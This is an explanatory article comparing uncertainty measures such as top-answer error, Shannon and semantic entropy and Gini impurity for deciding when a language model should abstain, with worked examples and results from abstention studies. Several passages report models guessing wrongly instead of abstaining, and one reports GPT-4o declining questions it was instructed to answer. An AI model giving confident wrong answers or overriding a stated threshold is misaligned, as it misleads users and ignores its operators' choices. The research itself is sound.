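# Which uncertainty measure should decide when a language model declines to answer

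## Declining to answer by a threshold on uncertainty

Language models answer factual questions whether or not they have learned the facts, and their wrong answers often read as smoothly as their right ones. Abstention is meant to withhold the answers most likely to be wrong. The system computes an uncertainty score from the model's possible answers to a question and declines to answer when the score exceeds a threshold. *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations* (Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to Chow, who proposed in 1970 that a classifier should make no prediction when it is uncertain.

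Researchers have put forward many formulas for the score and do not agree on which to use. Some of the disagreement is technical. The rest concerns what the number should stand for, since the chance that an answer is wrong and the extent of a model's ignorance are different quantities, and a system can decline on account of either. (Refusing a harmful request is a different problem, though Tomani and colleagues found that declining on uncertainty also filtered out between 70% and 99% of unsafe responses from models tuned on human feedback.)

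### From ten samples to a decision

A language model writes by drawing one word fragment after another from a probability distribution, so it can answer the same question differently on different runs. A setting called temperature controls this variation. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely next fragment; at 1, it picks each fragment with the probability it has assigned to it. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy*, Tjandra, Razzak and colleagues (2024) take one answer at temperature 0.1 as the model's standard response, and ten more at temperature 1 only to measure how much the answers vary. Ten is the usual number of samples in this literature, according to McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025) in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*.

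Suppose the question is in what year the Suez Canal opened. The canal opened in 1869; digging had begun in 1859. Ten samples from a middling model might come out like this:

- "1869" three times, "It opened in 1869" twice, "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" once
- "1859" twice, "It opened in 1859" once
- "1867" once

The six different strings here express only three different answers. To group them, the system passes pairs of answers to an entailment model, which predicts whether one sentence implies another. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. The shares of the groups, here 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, form the answer distribution. If a provider reveals the probability of each string, the system can instead add up those probabilities within each group and rescale the totals. McCabe and colleagues describe both versions. Many commercial providers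 don't reveal these probabilities, so counting is the only choice with them.

A measure now turns the distribution into a score. Three of the simplest candidates are these, with p standing for the share of a group and logarithms taken to base e, so that entropy comes out in units called nats:

| Measure | Formula | Suez question |
|---|---|---|
| Top-answer error | 1 − largest p | 0.40 |
| Shannon entropy | −Σ p ln p | 0.90 nats |
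| Gini impurity | 1 − Σ p² | 0.54 |

Top-answer error is the probability the model assigns to its most likely answer being wrong. Gini impurity is the probability that two independent samples disagree. Shannon entropy is the average surprise of a sample, where the surprise of an answer with probability p is −ln p. When Shannon entropy is computed over groups of answers that share a meaning, it is called semantic entropy. Top-answer error, Gini impurity and Shannon entropy each equal the expected penalty of the best available response under some rule for penalising errors, and the debate over which measure to use starts from this fact.

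Without the grouping step, the entropy over the six raw strings is 1.70 nats, nearly double the grouped value, although the extra spread comes only from phrasing. Tjandra and colleagues give the example of a model that replies in one run that the capital of France is Paris and in another that Paris is France's capital. A score computed on strings would count this difference in wording as uncertainty.

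The last step is to compare the entropy with a threshold. The system answers "1869" if the limit is 1 nat but declines if it is 0.75. Tjandra and colleagues tried nine limits between 0.25 and 2.25 nats, which is close to the whole range, because ten samples cannot produce an entropy above ln 10, or 2.30. Ten samples can easily produce an entropy that is too low, since rare answers may not turn up. They apply the rule to training questions. Where the entropy exceeds the limit, they set the target response to "I don't know the answer", and elsewhere they keep the model's standard response. They then fine-tune the model on these responses so that it learns to decline without ten extra runs for every question. A system can also apply the rule live, but it then needs the extra runs.

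### Coverage and selective risk

A score that ignores unanswered questions doesn't penalize a model for declining. Tjandra and colleagues imagine a model that answers all 2,500 questions in a set and gets 70% right, and a more cautious version that answers only ten and also gets 70% right. Their accuracy on answered questions is the same, but the cautious version is plainly worse because it leaves the other 2,490 unanswered.

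An evaluation needs two numbers, coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers. Selective risk is the average loss on those questions, which equals the error rate if each wrong answer has a loss of 1 and each right answer a loss of 0. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage and, if the uncertainty score is informative, selective risk too. To measure this trade-off, an evaluator sorts the questions from the lowest score to the highest and plots selective risk against coverage as the system answers more of them in that order. The area under this risk–coverage curve is the selective risk averaged over all levels of coverage, so a smaller area is better. A perfect score would keep selective risk at zero until the system had answered every question it gets right, while a score that carried no information would give a flat line at the model's overall error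 rate.

Tomani and colleagues plot accuracy, rather than error, against the share of questions declined. They tested a version of Llama 2, a 2023 Meta model, that Meta had tuned on human feedback, using questions from TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions. The model was right 84.4% of the time when it answered every question. When it declined the 5% of questions with the highest semantic entropy (computed with a slightly different formula from the one above), accuracy on the rest rose to 86.0%, and when it declined 25%, accuracy rose to 92.6%.

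Risk falls from 15.6% to 7.4% when the system declines a quarter of the questions. This is a real gain, but of the 25 questions declined in every 100, the model would have got about 10 wrong and 15 right. A perfect uncertainty score would have removed every error by declining fewer than 16 of every 100 questions.

Tjandra and colleagues propose combining the two numbers into one, the distance between a system's counts of wrong and right answers and those of an ideal system that answers everything correctly. The model that answers 2,500 questions scores 0.30 and the one that answers ten scores 0.71, where 0 is ideal. This ranks the two models sensibly, but it also fixes the weight of a wrong answer relative to a missing one, and the same weighting would not suit both a hospital and a quiz app. The curve lets whoever runs the system choose the weighting.

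### Order and scale

The choice of measure determines how such a system ranks questions, from the first it would decline to the last, and the scale on which its threshold is set.

Measuring entropy in bits raises the Suez question's score from 0.90 to 1.30. Every other question's score grows by the same factor, so the order stays the same, and a designer who adjusts the threshold to match gets the same system back. If the designer forgets to adjust it, the system will decline many more questions than before.

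For a change of order, take a second question: who won the Wimbledon singles title in 2016? Andy Murray won the men's title and Serena Williams the women's, and suppose that the ten samples split five and five. Top-answer error is 0.50, higher than the 0.40 of the Suez question. Entropy is 0.69 nats and Gini impurity 0.50, both lower than the Suez question's scores. If the system may answer only one of the two, top-answer error has it answer the question about the canal, while entropy and Gini impurity have it answer the one about tennis. No adjustment of thresholds will reconcile them. (Questions on which the model gives only two different answers can never produce such a conflict among themselves, because all three scores then rise and fall together. It takes a third answer somewhere.)

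When coverage is fixed, only the order of the scores matters. A company whose staff can check one question in ten by hand will send them the tenth with the highest scores, whatever the units. The risk–coverage curve and the area under it also depend only on the order. So does AUROC, the most common metric in this literature, which McCabe and colleagues explain as the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen right one. Random scores would give an AUROC of 0.5. Semantic entropy reached 0.85 on the TriviaQA answers above, but Tomani and colleagues got 0.46 for the untuned Llama 2 on a set of school mathematics problems, which means the scores were no use for ranking those answers.

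Scale matters when someone has to set the threshold in advance and accept the resulting coverage. A rule such as "answer only if the chance of error is below 30%" becomes a limit of 0.3 on top-answer error, if the model's probabilities can be trusted. The rule has no exact equivalent in entropy. A question with shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.64 nats, close to the tennis question's 0.69, but its top-answer error is 0.2 rather than 0.5. Scale also matters when a threshold is reused on new questions. Tjandra and colleagues picked their best limit on one set of questions and tested the resulting model on others, which is a harder test than AUROC and closer to actual use.

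With ten samples per question, any measure ranks questions coarsely. Top-answer error can take only ten values, from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, so in a set of thousands of questions, large numbers will tie. Entropy and Gini impurity can each take at most 42 values, because there are 42 ways to divide ten samples into groups by size. Some of the advantage a finer measure shows in an experiment may come from breaking ties, and that part would shrink with more samples.

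### Two sources of uncertainty

The questions about Suez and Wimbledon differ in a way that none of the three formulas measures. Everyone who asks about the canal wants the same date, and the model's samples vary because it has not learned that date reliably. This is epistemic uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that comes from not knowing the true distribution of answers. That distribution is how often each answer is the right one for the people who ask the question in those words. Better training or checking an encyclopedia would remove this uncertainty.

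The tennis question is ambiguous. Even a model with complete information about the tournament would have to guess which champion the asker meant. If half of askers meant the men's champion and half meant the women's, it would guess wrong half the time. This is aleatoric uncertainty, the part of the expected loss that would remain even if the model's predictions matched the true distribution. The model could reduce it by asking "men's or women's?" but not by learning more about tennis.

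The two parts add up to total uncertainty. A single set of ten samples can show at most the total, because a model that has learned both champions and a model that has not learned which of two dates is correct can each give five samples of one answer and five of the other. Researchers disagree about whether anything else can distinguish the two cases and whether a system should treat them differently.

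### How often leading models guess

Current models decline some questions even without an outside threshold, but they differ widely in how readily they do so. The best public figures come from Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests language models. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the firm's test. Models answer short factual questions in fields such as law, health and software without search tools, and are told to answer only if confident. A grading model marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The current version has 3,000 questions, which are meant to have a single right answer. The program that writes them revises or discards ambiguous ones, so the test is mostly about epistemic uncertainty.

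Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines "hallucination rate" as incorrect answers divided by all replies that were not correct, including partial answers and abstentions. This is roughly how often a model guesses wrongly when it does not know the answer, but it is easy to misread as the share of the model's answers that are wrong.

In November 2026 the rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for its sibling GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) had put Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Gemini 4 Argon at 4%. For the last three models the published scores are enough to work out approximate coverage and selective risk, leaving partial answers aside:

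| Model | Correct | Hallucination rate | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | 63% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 50% | 83% | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 gets more questions right than either Gemini model, and about one in five of its answers is wrong. Which of the three is preferable depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The firm's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones, giving the two equal weight, and by that measure Carbon wins with 54 points to 48. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge an oddity of this scoring. In the first version of the test, in 2025, a model that declined every question would have come fourth out of 36.

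The table compares three different models rather than one model at three thresholds, so it doesn't show what an uncertainty threshold would do for any of them. It does show how much the choice of measure could matter. If Opus 5.5 cut its coverage from 83% to 65% using a measure that ranked every wrong answer as more uncertain than every right one, it would keep all its right answers and make no errors. If it declined the same number of questions at random, about a fifth of its remaining answers would still be wrong, and it would lose about 14 right answers per hundred questions. Real measures fall between these two cases, and there are four main views on which to choose.

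One view is that the designer should specify how bad each kind of error is, then use whichever measure equals the expected loss of the best available response. Defenders of entropy want a general-purpose score that reflects the whole answer distribution, including how the remaining probability is divided among the answers below the top one. Others favour variance, or disagreement weighted by meaning, so that a split between 1869 and 1867 counts for less than a split between 1869 and 1969. A fourth view is that only uncertainty due to missing knowledge should trigger a refusal, so a model that can correctly name both the men's and women's Wimbledon champions should not decline merely because its answers are split between them.

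## The view that the cost of errors should choose the measure

Chow treated declining as an action with its own loss, a number for how bad the outcome is. Suppose that declining always has a loss of ε. The loss from an answer depends on the truth, so the system can only calculate an expected loss from its beliefs. It finds the answer with the lowest expected loss and gives that answer if the expected loss is no more than ε. Otherwise it declines. No other rule has a lower expected loss under the same beliefs, because this one picks the option with the lower expected loss on each question. *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplham, 2025) sets out the rule for any loss function, which assigns a loss to each answer under each possible truth.

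The system compares ε with the Bayes risk, which is the expected loss of the best available action given the system's beliefs. DeGroot (1962) and Dawid (1998) showed that the Bayes risk can serve as a measure of uncertainty. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) call this result underappreciated and use it to build a general account of uncertainty in machine learning. They argue that the choice of measure need not be arbitrary, because specifying a loss determines the measure, and that people with different losses may need different measures.

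"Best" here means best only according to the system's beliefs. A model that assigns all its probability to 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened has a Bayes risk of zero, even though the correct year is 1869.

### Four losses and the measures they produce

In the earlier Suez question, the shares were 0.6 on 1869, 0.3 on 1859 and 0.1 on 1867. If we treat these shares as the system's beliefs about the truth, we can derive an uncertainty measure from a loss. The measure is the lowest expected loss that any response can achieve.

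Zero-one loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so the expected loss of answer *a* is 1 − p(*a*). The most likely answer minimizes this, and its expected loss is the top-answer error.

Squared loss applies when answers are numbers. If the system replies a and the truth is y, the loss is (a − y)². Write m for the mean of the beliefs. The expected loss then splits into two terms:

Σ p(y)(y − m)² + (a − m)²

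The left-hand term is the variance, which the system's reply cannot change. The right-hand term is zero when a = m, so the best reply is the mean and the Bayes risk is the variance. For the Suez question, the mean is 1865.8 and the variance is 20.2, a standard deviation of about four and a half years. A system with this loss that had to name a whole year would answer 1866, which appears in none of its samples.

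Log loss and Brier loss apply when the response is a full set of probabilities, like a weather forecast. Under log loss, a forecaster who gave probability q to the answer that turns out to be true loses −ln q. The expected loss is

−Σ p ln q = −Σ p ln p + Σ p ln(p/q)

The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs and the forecast. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p for every answer. The best forecast therefore matches the forecaster's real beliefs, which leaves only Shannon entropy.

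Brier loss adds up the squared gaps between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for the true answer and 0 for every other. The expected loss is

1 − 2Σ pq + Σ q² = (1 − Σ p²) + Σ (q − p)²

Again the honest forecast removes the last term, and what is left is Gini impurity.

| Loss | Response | Best response | Bayes risk | Suez question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | One answer | Most likely answer | Top-answer error | 0.40 |
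| Squared | One number | Mean | Variance | 20.2 years² |
| Log | Probabilities | Real beliefs | Shannon entropy | 0.90 nats |
| Brier | Probabilities | Real beliefs | Gini impurity | 0.54 |

Bickford Smith and colleagues give the proofs for squared and log loss and credit them to Dawid. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, derive the measures for log, Brier and zero-one loss. They treat all three as proper scoring rules, which are losses on stated probabilities that are lowest in expectation when the forecaster reports honestly. Zero-one loss is proper only in a weak sense, because it depends only on the forecast's top answer, so a forecaster who exaggerates without changing that answer does as well as an honest one.

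The kind of response a system gives narrows the choice of measure. A system that prints either "1869" or "I don't know" gives no probabilities, so its users can't apply log loss or Brier loss to its responses. If they mind every wrong date equally, their loss is zero-one, and the matching measure is top-answer error.

Hofman and colleagues note that Gini impurity is also the chance of error for someone who picks an answer at random according to the probabilities. A chatbot that runs at temperature 1 and shows the user its first sample picks answers this way, so its expected zero-one loss on the Suez question is 0.54. Its operator could use Gini impurity to decide when the chatbot declines, or could lower the expected loss to 0.40 by showing the most common answer instead.

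### A loss behind almost every measure

Defenders of entropy can correctly point out that log loss is a loss like any other. The same defence works for nearly every proposed formula.

Any Bayes risk is a concave function of the probabilities. The expected loss of one fixed response is linear in the probabilities, so its graph is a straight line (or a flat plane, with more than two answers). The Bayes risk at each point is the height of the lowest line, and the minimum of a set of straight lines can only bend downwards. For an uncertainty measure, concavity means that a blend of two sets of beliefs is at least as uncertain as the two are on average.

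The converse is more surprising. Take any concave function H, and suppose that a forecaster states the probabilities q. Lay a plane that touches H at q. If the true answer turns out to be y, charge the forecaster the height of the plane at the corner where y is certain. As a formula, where e_y stands for certainty in y, the loss is

S(q, y) = H(q) + ∇H(q) · (e_y − q)

For someone with beliefs p, the expected loss is the height of the plane at p. A plane that touches a concave function never passes below it, so the expected loss is at least H(p), and it equals H(p) when the forecast is p. The loss S is therefore a proper scoring rule, and its Bayes risk is H. Hofman and colleagues take this result from Gneiting and Raftery (2007), who built on work by Savage. For example, starting from Gini impurity gives 1 − 2q_y + Σ q², which is the Brier loss in expanded form.

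Even a crude measure such as the number of distinct answers corresponds to a loss function. Suppose the system responds with a list. Its loss is 1 for each answer on the list, but infinite if the true answer is missing. It will then list every answer to which it gives nonzero probability, and its Bayes risk is the length of the list, which is 3 for the Suez question. Someone who would rather read a hundred candidate dates than run a one-in-a-million risk of missing the true one should rank questions this way, but few people who ask when a canal opened have that preference.

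The result does not cover every formula. For example, the square of top-answer error is not concave, so it is not the Bayes risk of any loss. But it ranks questions in the same order as top-answer error, so it would work just as well for deciding when to decline. Being the Bayes risk of some loss is therefore a weak reason to choose a measure, unless that loss reflects how errors affect the people who rely on the answers.

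### The price of a wrong answer

For a system that gives one answer or none, the simplest scoring scheme needs three numbers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that test questions state them openly. A right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer scores −t/(1 − t), where t is a level of confidence that the tester picks. If the system's best answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

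p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive exactly when p is greater than t, so the system should answer when its confidence exceeds t and decline otherwise.

The penalty is 1 for t = 0.5, 3 for t = 0.75, and 9 for t = 0.9. The 2025 preprint gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, which contradicts its own formula because that penalty makes guessing worthwhile at any confidence above two thirds. The version published in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), has the correct figure. On the Suez question, a system that assigns its top answer a probability of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.2 if the penalty is 1, and −0.6 if it is 3.

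Other researchers write the same rule with different numbers. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) scores a right answer 1 − t and a wrong one −t, which only multiplies every score by 1 − t. In Chow's terms, a wrong answer costs 1, a right one costs 0 and declining costs 1 − t. A confidence threshold of 0.75 therefore means declining when the top answer has more than a 0.25 chance of being wrong.

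Raising the threshold t makes the system decline more questions, but it doesn't change how the measure ranks them. As long as all wrong answers are equally bad, how bad they are gives no reason to choose one measure over another.

The rule needs a value of p that matches how often the system is right. Terven and colleagues changed only how they estimated p for answers from Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba. Their baseline asked the model whether its own answer was true, then rescaled the reply to fit the model's accuracy on 500 questions. Their alternative was a selector, a modified copy of the model trained on 8,000 examples to predict whether an answer was correct. On 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with results pooled over thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of given answers that were wrong from 23.0% to 14.5%.

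The improvement carried over only partly to NQ-Open, another set of questions. The selector still beat the baseline there but scored worse than a system that never answers. Terven and colleagues had fitted the probabilities on TriviaQA and reused them unchanged. Because the measure and the thresholds stayed the same, both the gain and the failure came from the estimate of p.

### Errors that cost different amounts

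Some wrong answers are worse than others. Kalai and colleagues observe that a made-up acronym meaning does less harm than a made-up elevator capacity limit, and that overstating the limit is especially dangerous.

Suppose someone asks a model whether an elevator's manufacturer was founded in 1926 or 1962, and whether the elevator can carry twelve people or only eight. The model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 1926 and 0.2 to 1962, and 0.8 to twelve people and 0.2 to eight. Declining to answer incurs a loss of 0.5.

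If either error about the founding year costs 1, the best answer is 1926, and the Bayes risk is 0.2. The system should answer.

For the capacity, say that replying "eight" when the truth is twelve costs 1, because some people wait for the next trip. Replying "twelve" when the truth is eight costs 10. The expected losses are then:

- "twelve": 0.2 × 10 = 2
- "eight": 0.8 × 1 = 0.8

The Bayes risk is the smaller figure, 0.8, which is more than the cost of declining. The system should decline.

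Both questions have a top-answer error of 0.2, a Shannon entropy of 0.50 nats, and a Gini impurity of 0.32. These measures are symmetric, meaning they depend only on the probabilities, not on which answer has which probability. Any other symmetric measure would give the two questions the same score, so no threshold on it could separate them.

The losses also change which answer is best. If declining carried a loss of 0.9, the system should reply "eight", even though it assigns "twelve" four times the probability. A system that can only give its most likely answer would have an expected loss of 2, so it should still decline.

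More generally, let q be the probability that the limit is eight. The Bayes risk is the smaller of 10q and 1 − q. It peaks when q is 1/11, or about 9%, whereas Shannon entropy peaks at 50%. If declining carries a loss of 0.5, the system should reply "twelve" when q is below 5%, reply "eight" when it is above 50%, and decline in between. A model that assigns 90% probability to twelve is close to the maximum Bayes risk, although it would count as fairly certain under any symmetric measure.

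This argument is arithmetic and doesn't depend on an experiment. Hofman and colleagues leave unequal costs to future work. In practice, someone would have to tell the system which questions are like the capacity question, because the answer distribution doesn't contain that information.

### The best order for declining

When the threshold is not fixed and only the order of questions matters, Hofman and colleagues prove that the loss still determines the best order. The expected area under the risk–coverage curve is smallest when the system answers questions from lowest to highest expected loss.

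Three questions with expected losses of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 show why. If the system answers them in that order, the average loss is 0.1 after one answer, 0.2 after two and 0.3 after three, and the mean of these averages is 0.2. In the reverse order, the averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, and their mean is 0.4. The first question answered counts towards every average, while the last counts only towards the final one. For n questions, the weight of the question in position j is 1/j + 1/(j+1) + … + 1/n, which shrinks as j grows. By the rearrangement inequality, the total is smallest when the largest weights go with the smallest losses.

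The same order is also best at each level of coverage, because the average loss over any number of questions is lowest when the system picks those with the lowest expected losses. But calculating these losses requires the true probabilities, which the system does not know, so it must use the Bayes risk under its own beliefs instead. Hofman and colleagues warn that poor beliefs will make the ranking less accurate and reduce the benefit.

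They tested the idea on Covertype, a dataset in which the task is to predict the type of forest on a patch of land from map data. The predictor was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, in this case twenty. They ranked 10,000 test cases by three measures and computed the area under the curve for three losses, repeating everything three times. Lower numbers are better:

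| Loss used for scoring | Shannon entropy | Gini impurity | Top-answer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-one | 0.234 | 0.217 | 0.204 |
| Log | 0.916 | 0.915 | 0.942 |
| Brier | 0.368 | 0.358 | 0.356 |

Under zero-one loss, ranking by top-answer error clearly does better than ranking by entropy, with an average error rate of 20.4% against 23.4% and a variation of only about 0.4 points between runs. The matching measure does no better under the other two losses. Entropy and Gini impurity are level under log loss, as are Gini impurity and top-answer error under Brier loss, with gaps much smaller than the variation between runs. A second dataset, of poker hands, gave the same ranking under zero-one loss (0.171, 0.159 and 0.156), but the variation there was as large as the gaps. The experiments therefore support using top-answer error when every mistake counts the same, but they are weak evidence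 for the general rule that the measure should match the loss, which rests mainly on the proof.

The advantage also depends on how many answers are plausible. In an earlier version of the work, *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025), Hofman and colleagues note that the measures may hardly differ on data where the uncertainty is between only a few classes, such as CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories.

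The ranking of losses reversed when the task was to detect unfamiliar images. Hofman and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then mixed in photographs from other collections and tested how well each measure picked them out. They used only the epistemic part of each measure, which reflects how much several versions of the classifier disagree. With an ensemble of five networks and house numbers as the unfamiliar images, the log-loss version reached an AUROC of 0.872, the Brier version 0.868 and the zero-one version 0.776. The log-loss version also came first in all their other tests of this kind.

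The zero-one version did badly because its epistemic part is zero whenever all the networks prefer the same category, even if one is 95% sure and another 40%. These differences in confidence are a useful sign that an image is unfamiliar, but they don't affect which category the classifier would name. Hofman and colleagues conclude that the best measure depends on the task. But their theorem does not imply that log loss should be best at spotting unfamiliar images, and they caution that the result could change with other kinds of images.

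All of these predictors are classifiers that choose from a fixed list of labels, whereas a language model's answers are open-ended and their probabilities are often estimated from ten samples. The theorem also applies to language models, but the size of the gain may differ from that on Covertype.

### When nobody can state the loss

Chow's rule depends on losses that most people have never written down. Bickford Smith and colleagues concede that it can be hard to know what the loss should be. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* goes further, calling penalties based on real harm impractical because the harm differs between problems, applications and groups of users. According to Kalai and colleagues, OpenAI's guidance only ranks the outcomes, with a right answer first, no answer second and a wrong answer last. Any confidence threshold t between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so the ranking doesn't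 determine whether a model should answer at 60% confidence.

One reply is that rough costs are often enough. In the elevator example, the system declines unless overstating the capacity costs less than 2.5, since 0.2 × 2.5 equals the cost of declining. An operator who is sure that overloading is at least three times as bad as a wasted trip doesn't need a more precise figure. An operator who is unsure can average over the possible costs, which Bickford Smith and colleagues mention as using a random loss. If the cost is equally likely to be 1 or 10, its average is 5.5. The expected loss of answering "twelve" is then 1.1, but the Bayes risk is still 0.8, so the system declines.

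Kalai and colleagues prefer to state the penalties in the question. Under what they call an open rubric, the instructions state how the tester will score errors and abstentions. The threshold can be arbitrary, because a good model should be able to follow any threshold. They tested four leading models of late 2025 (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5) this way on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, but still far too rarely. With error penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

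A simple check improved the scores at every penalty. The model answered twice and judged whether the two answers agreed. If they disagreed, it declined, or chose the better answer when errors carried no penalty. This check estimates Gini impurity, the chance that two independent samples differ, from a single pair. It helped even though the scoring treated all errors alike, which in theory makes top-answer error the better measure. The two measures can't be distinguished with only two samples. The estimate took little compute and was of a slightly mismatched measure, but it was still better than the model's own judgement.

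Another reply is that using entropy because no loss has been specified amounts to adopting log loss. This is a good answer to anyone who calls entropy neutral. It is less convincing against a developer who has one model and millions of users, cannot ask each of them how bad each kind of error would be, and wants a score that works tolerably for most. That developer needs to know how much worse the results are with a mismatched measure. On the Covertype dataset, using entropy raised average error by three percentage points.

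### Confidence thresholds inside the models

Models that decline without an outside rule seem to follow something like Chow's rule. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 1,000 SimpleQA questions in multiple-choice form. In the first round the model had to pick one of four answers, and in the second it could also decline. They took the probability of the chosen answer in the first round, rescaled it to match the model's accuracy, and used it to predict when the model would decline in the second.

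This confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty, its wording or how easily relevant facts could be retrieved, with an effect about ten times as large as that of any of these. GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or decline at a confidence of about 77%, which corresponds to a penalty of 3.3 for each wrong answer in the scoring scheme above. The prompt included an instruction to be careful and a false warning that some questions might have no correct option, so a different prompt might well give a different threshold.

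The threshold was also very soft, as GPT-4o sometimes answered well below 77% and sometimes declined well above it. It declined 56.6% of the questions, yet its accuracy on the rest was only 69.1%, up from 63.7% when it had to answer everything. At a penalty of 3.3, an accuracy of 69.1% results in a net loss.

To test whether confidence causes abstention, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added that difference while it read new questions. The model declined 66.5% of the time when pushed towards low confidence and 7.0% when pushed towards high confidence. About two thirds of the effect came from probability shifting between the answers and the option to decline, and about a quarter from a change in how the model turned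 confidence into a decision.

The models only loosely followed the threshold the researchers gave them. At 80% confidence, GPT-4o declined half the time even when the threshold was 46%. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that it treats errors as worse than needless abstentions. The instructions may also have contributed, since they described declining as asking an all-knowing model for advice, which makes it sound attractive. Other models weighed their confidence against the threshold differently, which the researchers took as a sign that each model has its own implicit penalties. Abstention also depended on the confidence a model reported when asked, even though this predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, so the internal score is not simply top-answer error.

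Stated payoffs can move these implicit thresholds. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) told models that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and "I don't know" earned 0.4. They also asked the models to state their confidence and follow principles of honesty. Under those payoffs, a model should answer only if it is more than 70% confident. Of the components they varied, the payoff for declining had the strongest effect. On questions about little-known facts, GPT-5 mini's coverage fell from 97% to 56%, and the share of its answers that were wrong fell from 53% to 36%. That share is still above 30%, the rate at which answering and declining earn the same, so GPT-5 mini would have earned more points by declining every question.

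## The case for entropy and its generalizations

A developer can use Shannon entropy to score a model's uncertainty without knowing how much harm a wrong answer would do. Defenders of entropy can accept that this amounts to adopting log loss and still argue that log loss is a reasonable default, because it depends only on the probability the model gave to the correct answer, not on how people use the model's response.

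Entropy also responds to differences that top-answer error ignores. Suppose a model assigns 60% to its top answer on two questions. On the first, a single rival gets the other 40%, and on the second, four rivals get 10% each. Top-answer error is 0.4 both times, while entropy is 0.67 nats for the first question and 1.23 for the second. If both top answers really had a 60% chance of being correct, someone who minds all errors equally would have no reason to treat the questions differently. But models' probabilities are often wrong, and a model that offers five incompatible dates for one event has probably not learned the date. By this argument, spreading the remaining probability over several answers would suggest that the 60% is too high. This is a claim about how models behave, so it needs experimental support.

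### Shannon's conditions

Entropy has a mathematical pedigree too. In 1948 Claude Shannon proved that it is the only measure, up to the choice of unit, that meets three conditions:

- It changes continuously with the probabilities.
- Among equally likely answers, it grows with their number.
- If someone splits a choice into two stages, the total is the entropy of the first stage plus the average entropy of the second.

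The last condition, a form of the chain rule, explains why grouping answers by meaning lowered the entropy for the Suez question. Writing an answer is in effect a choice of meaning followed by a choice of phrasing. The entropy over the six strings was 1.70 nats, of which 0.90 comes from the choice between 1869, 1859 and 1867. The remaining 0.80 is the average entropy of the phrasing once the year is fixed. Gini impurity follows a similar rule, except that the phrasing term is weighted by the squared probabilities of the meanings, while top-answer error follows no such rule.

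Additivity is a weak reason to prefer entropy for single questions, because a system that only compares scores with a threshold never adds them up. It matters more for agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the chain rule to write the uncertainty of a whole task as a sum over the agent's actions and the replies it receives. The paper's pilot study used the entropy of a model's word choices to predict which simulated retail and telecom tasks the model would fail. The AUROC was 0.58 and 0.61 for GPT-4.1 and 0.47 and 0.66 for Kimi-K2.5, where 0.5 is chance. However, the study averaged the uncertainty over the agent's turns, so it did not test the sum.

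### Semantic entropy and its rivals

Most of the evidence on how well entropy detects errors comes from studies of semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) developed it into a test for confabulations, which they define as answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. A model that confabulates tends to give a different answer each time it is asked the same question, so comparing its answers can reveal a confabulation even when the person checking doesn't know the right answer.

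This method produced the 0.90 nats for the Suez question. The system groups answers one at a time, comparing each new answer with the existing groups and starting another group if none matches.

Some versions then rescale the entropy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark of detection methods, divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, so that scores run from 0 to 1. The Suez question would score 0.39. Rescaling does not change the ranking of questions as long as every question gets the same number of samples.

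In the original tests, semantic entropy beat older methods such as asking a model whether its own answer was true. According to McCabe and colleagues, the version that only counts answers performed about as well as the one that uses the model's probabilities. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) still described semantic entropy as state of the art, and proposed a Bayesian estimate to reduce its main drawback, the computation needed for the extra samples.

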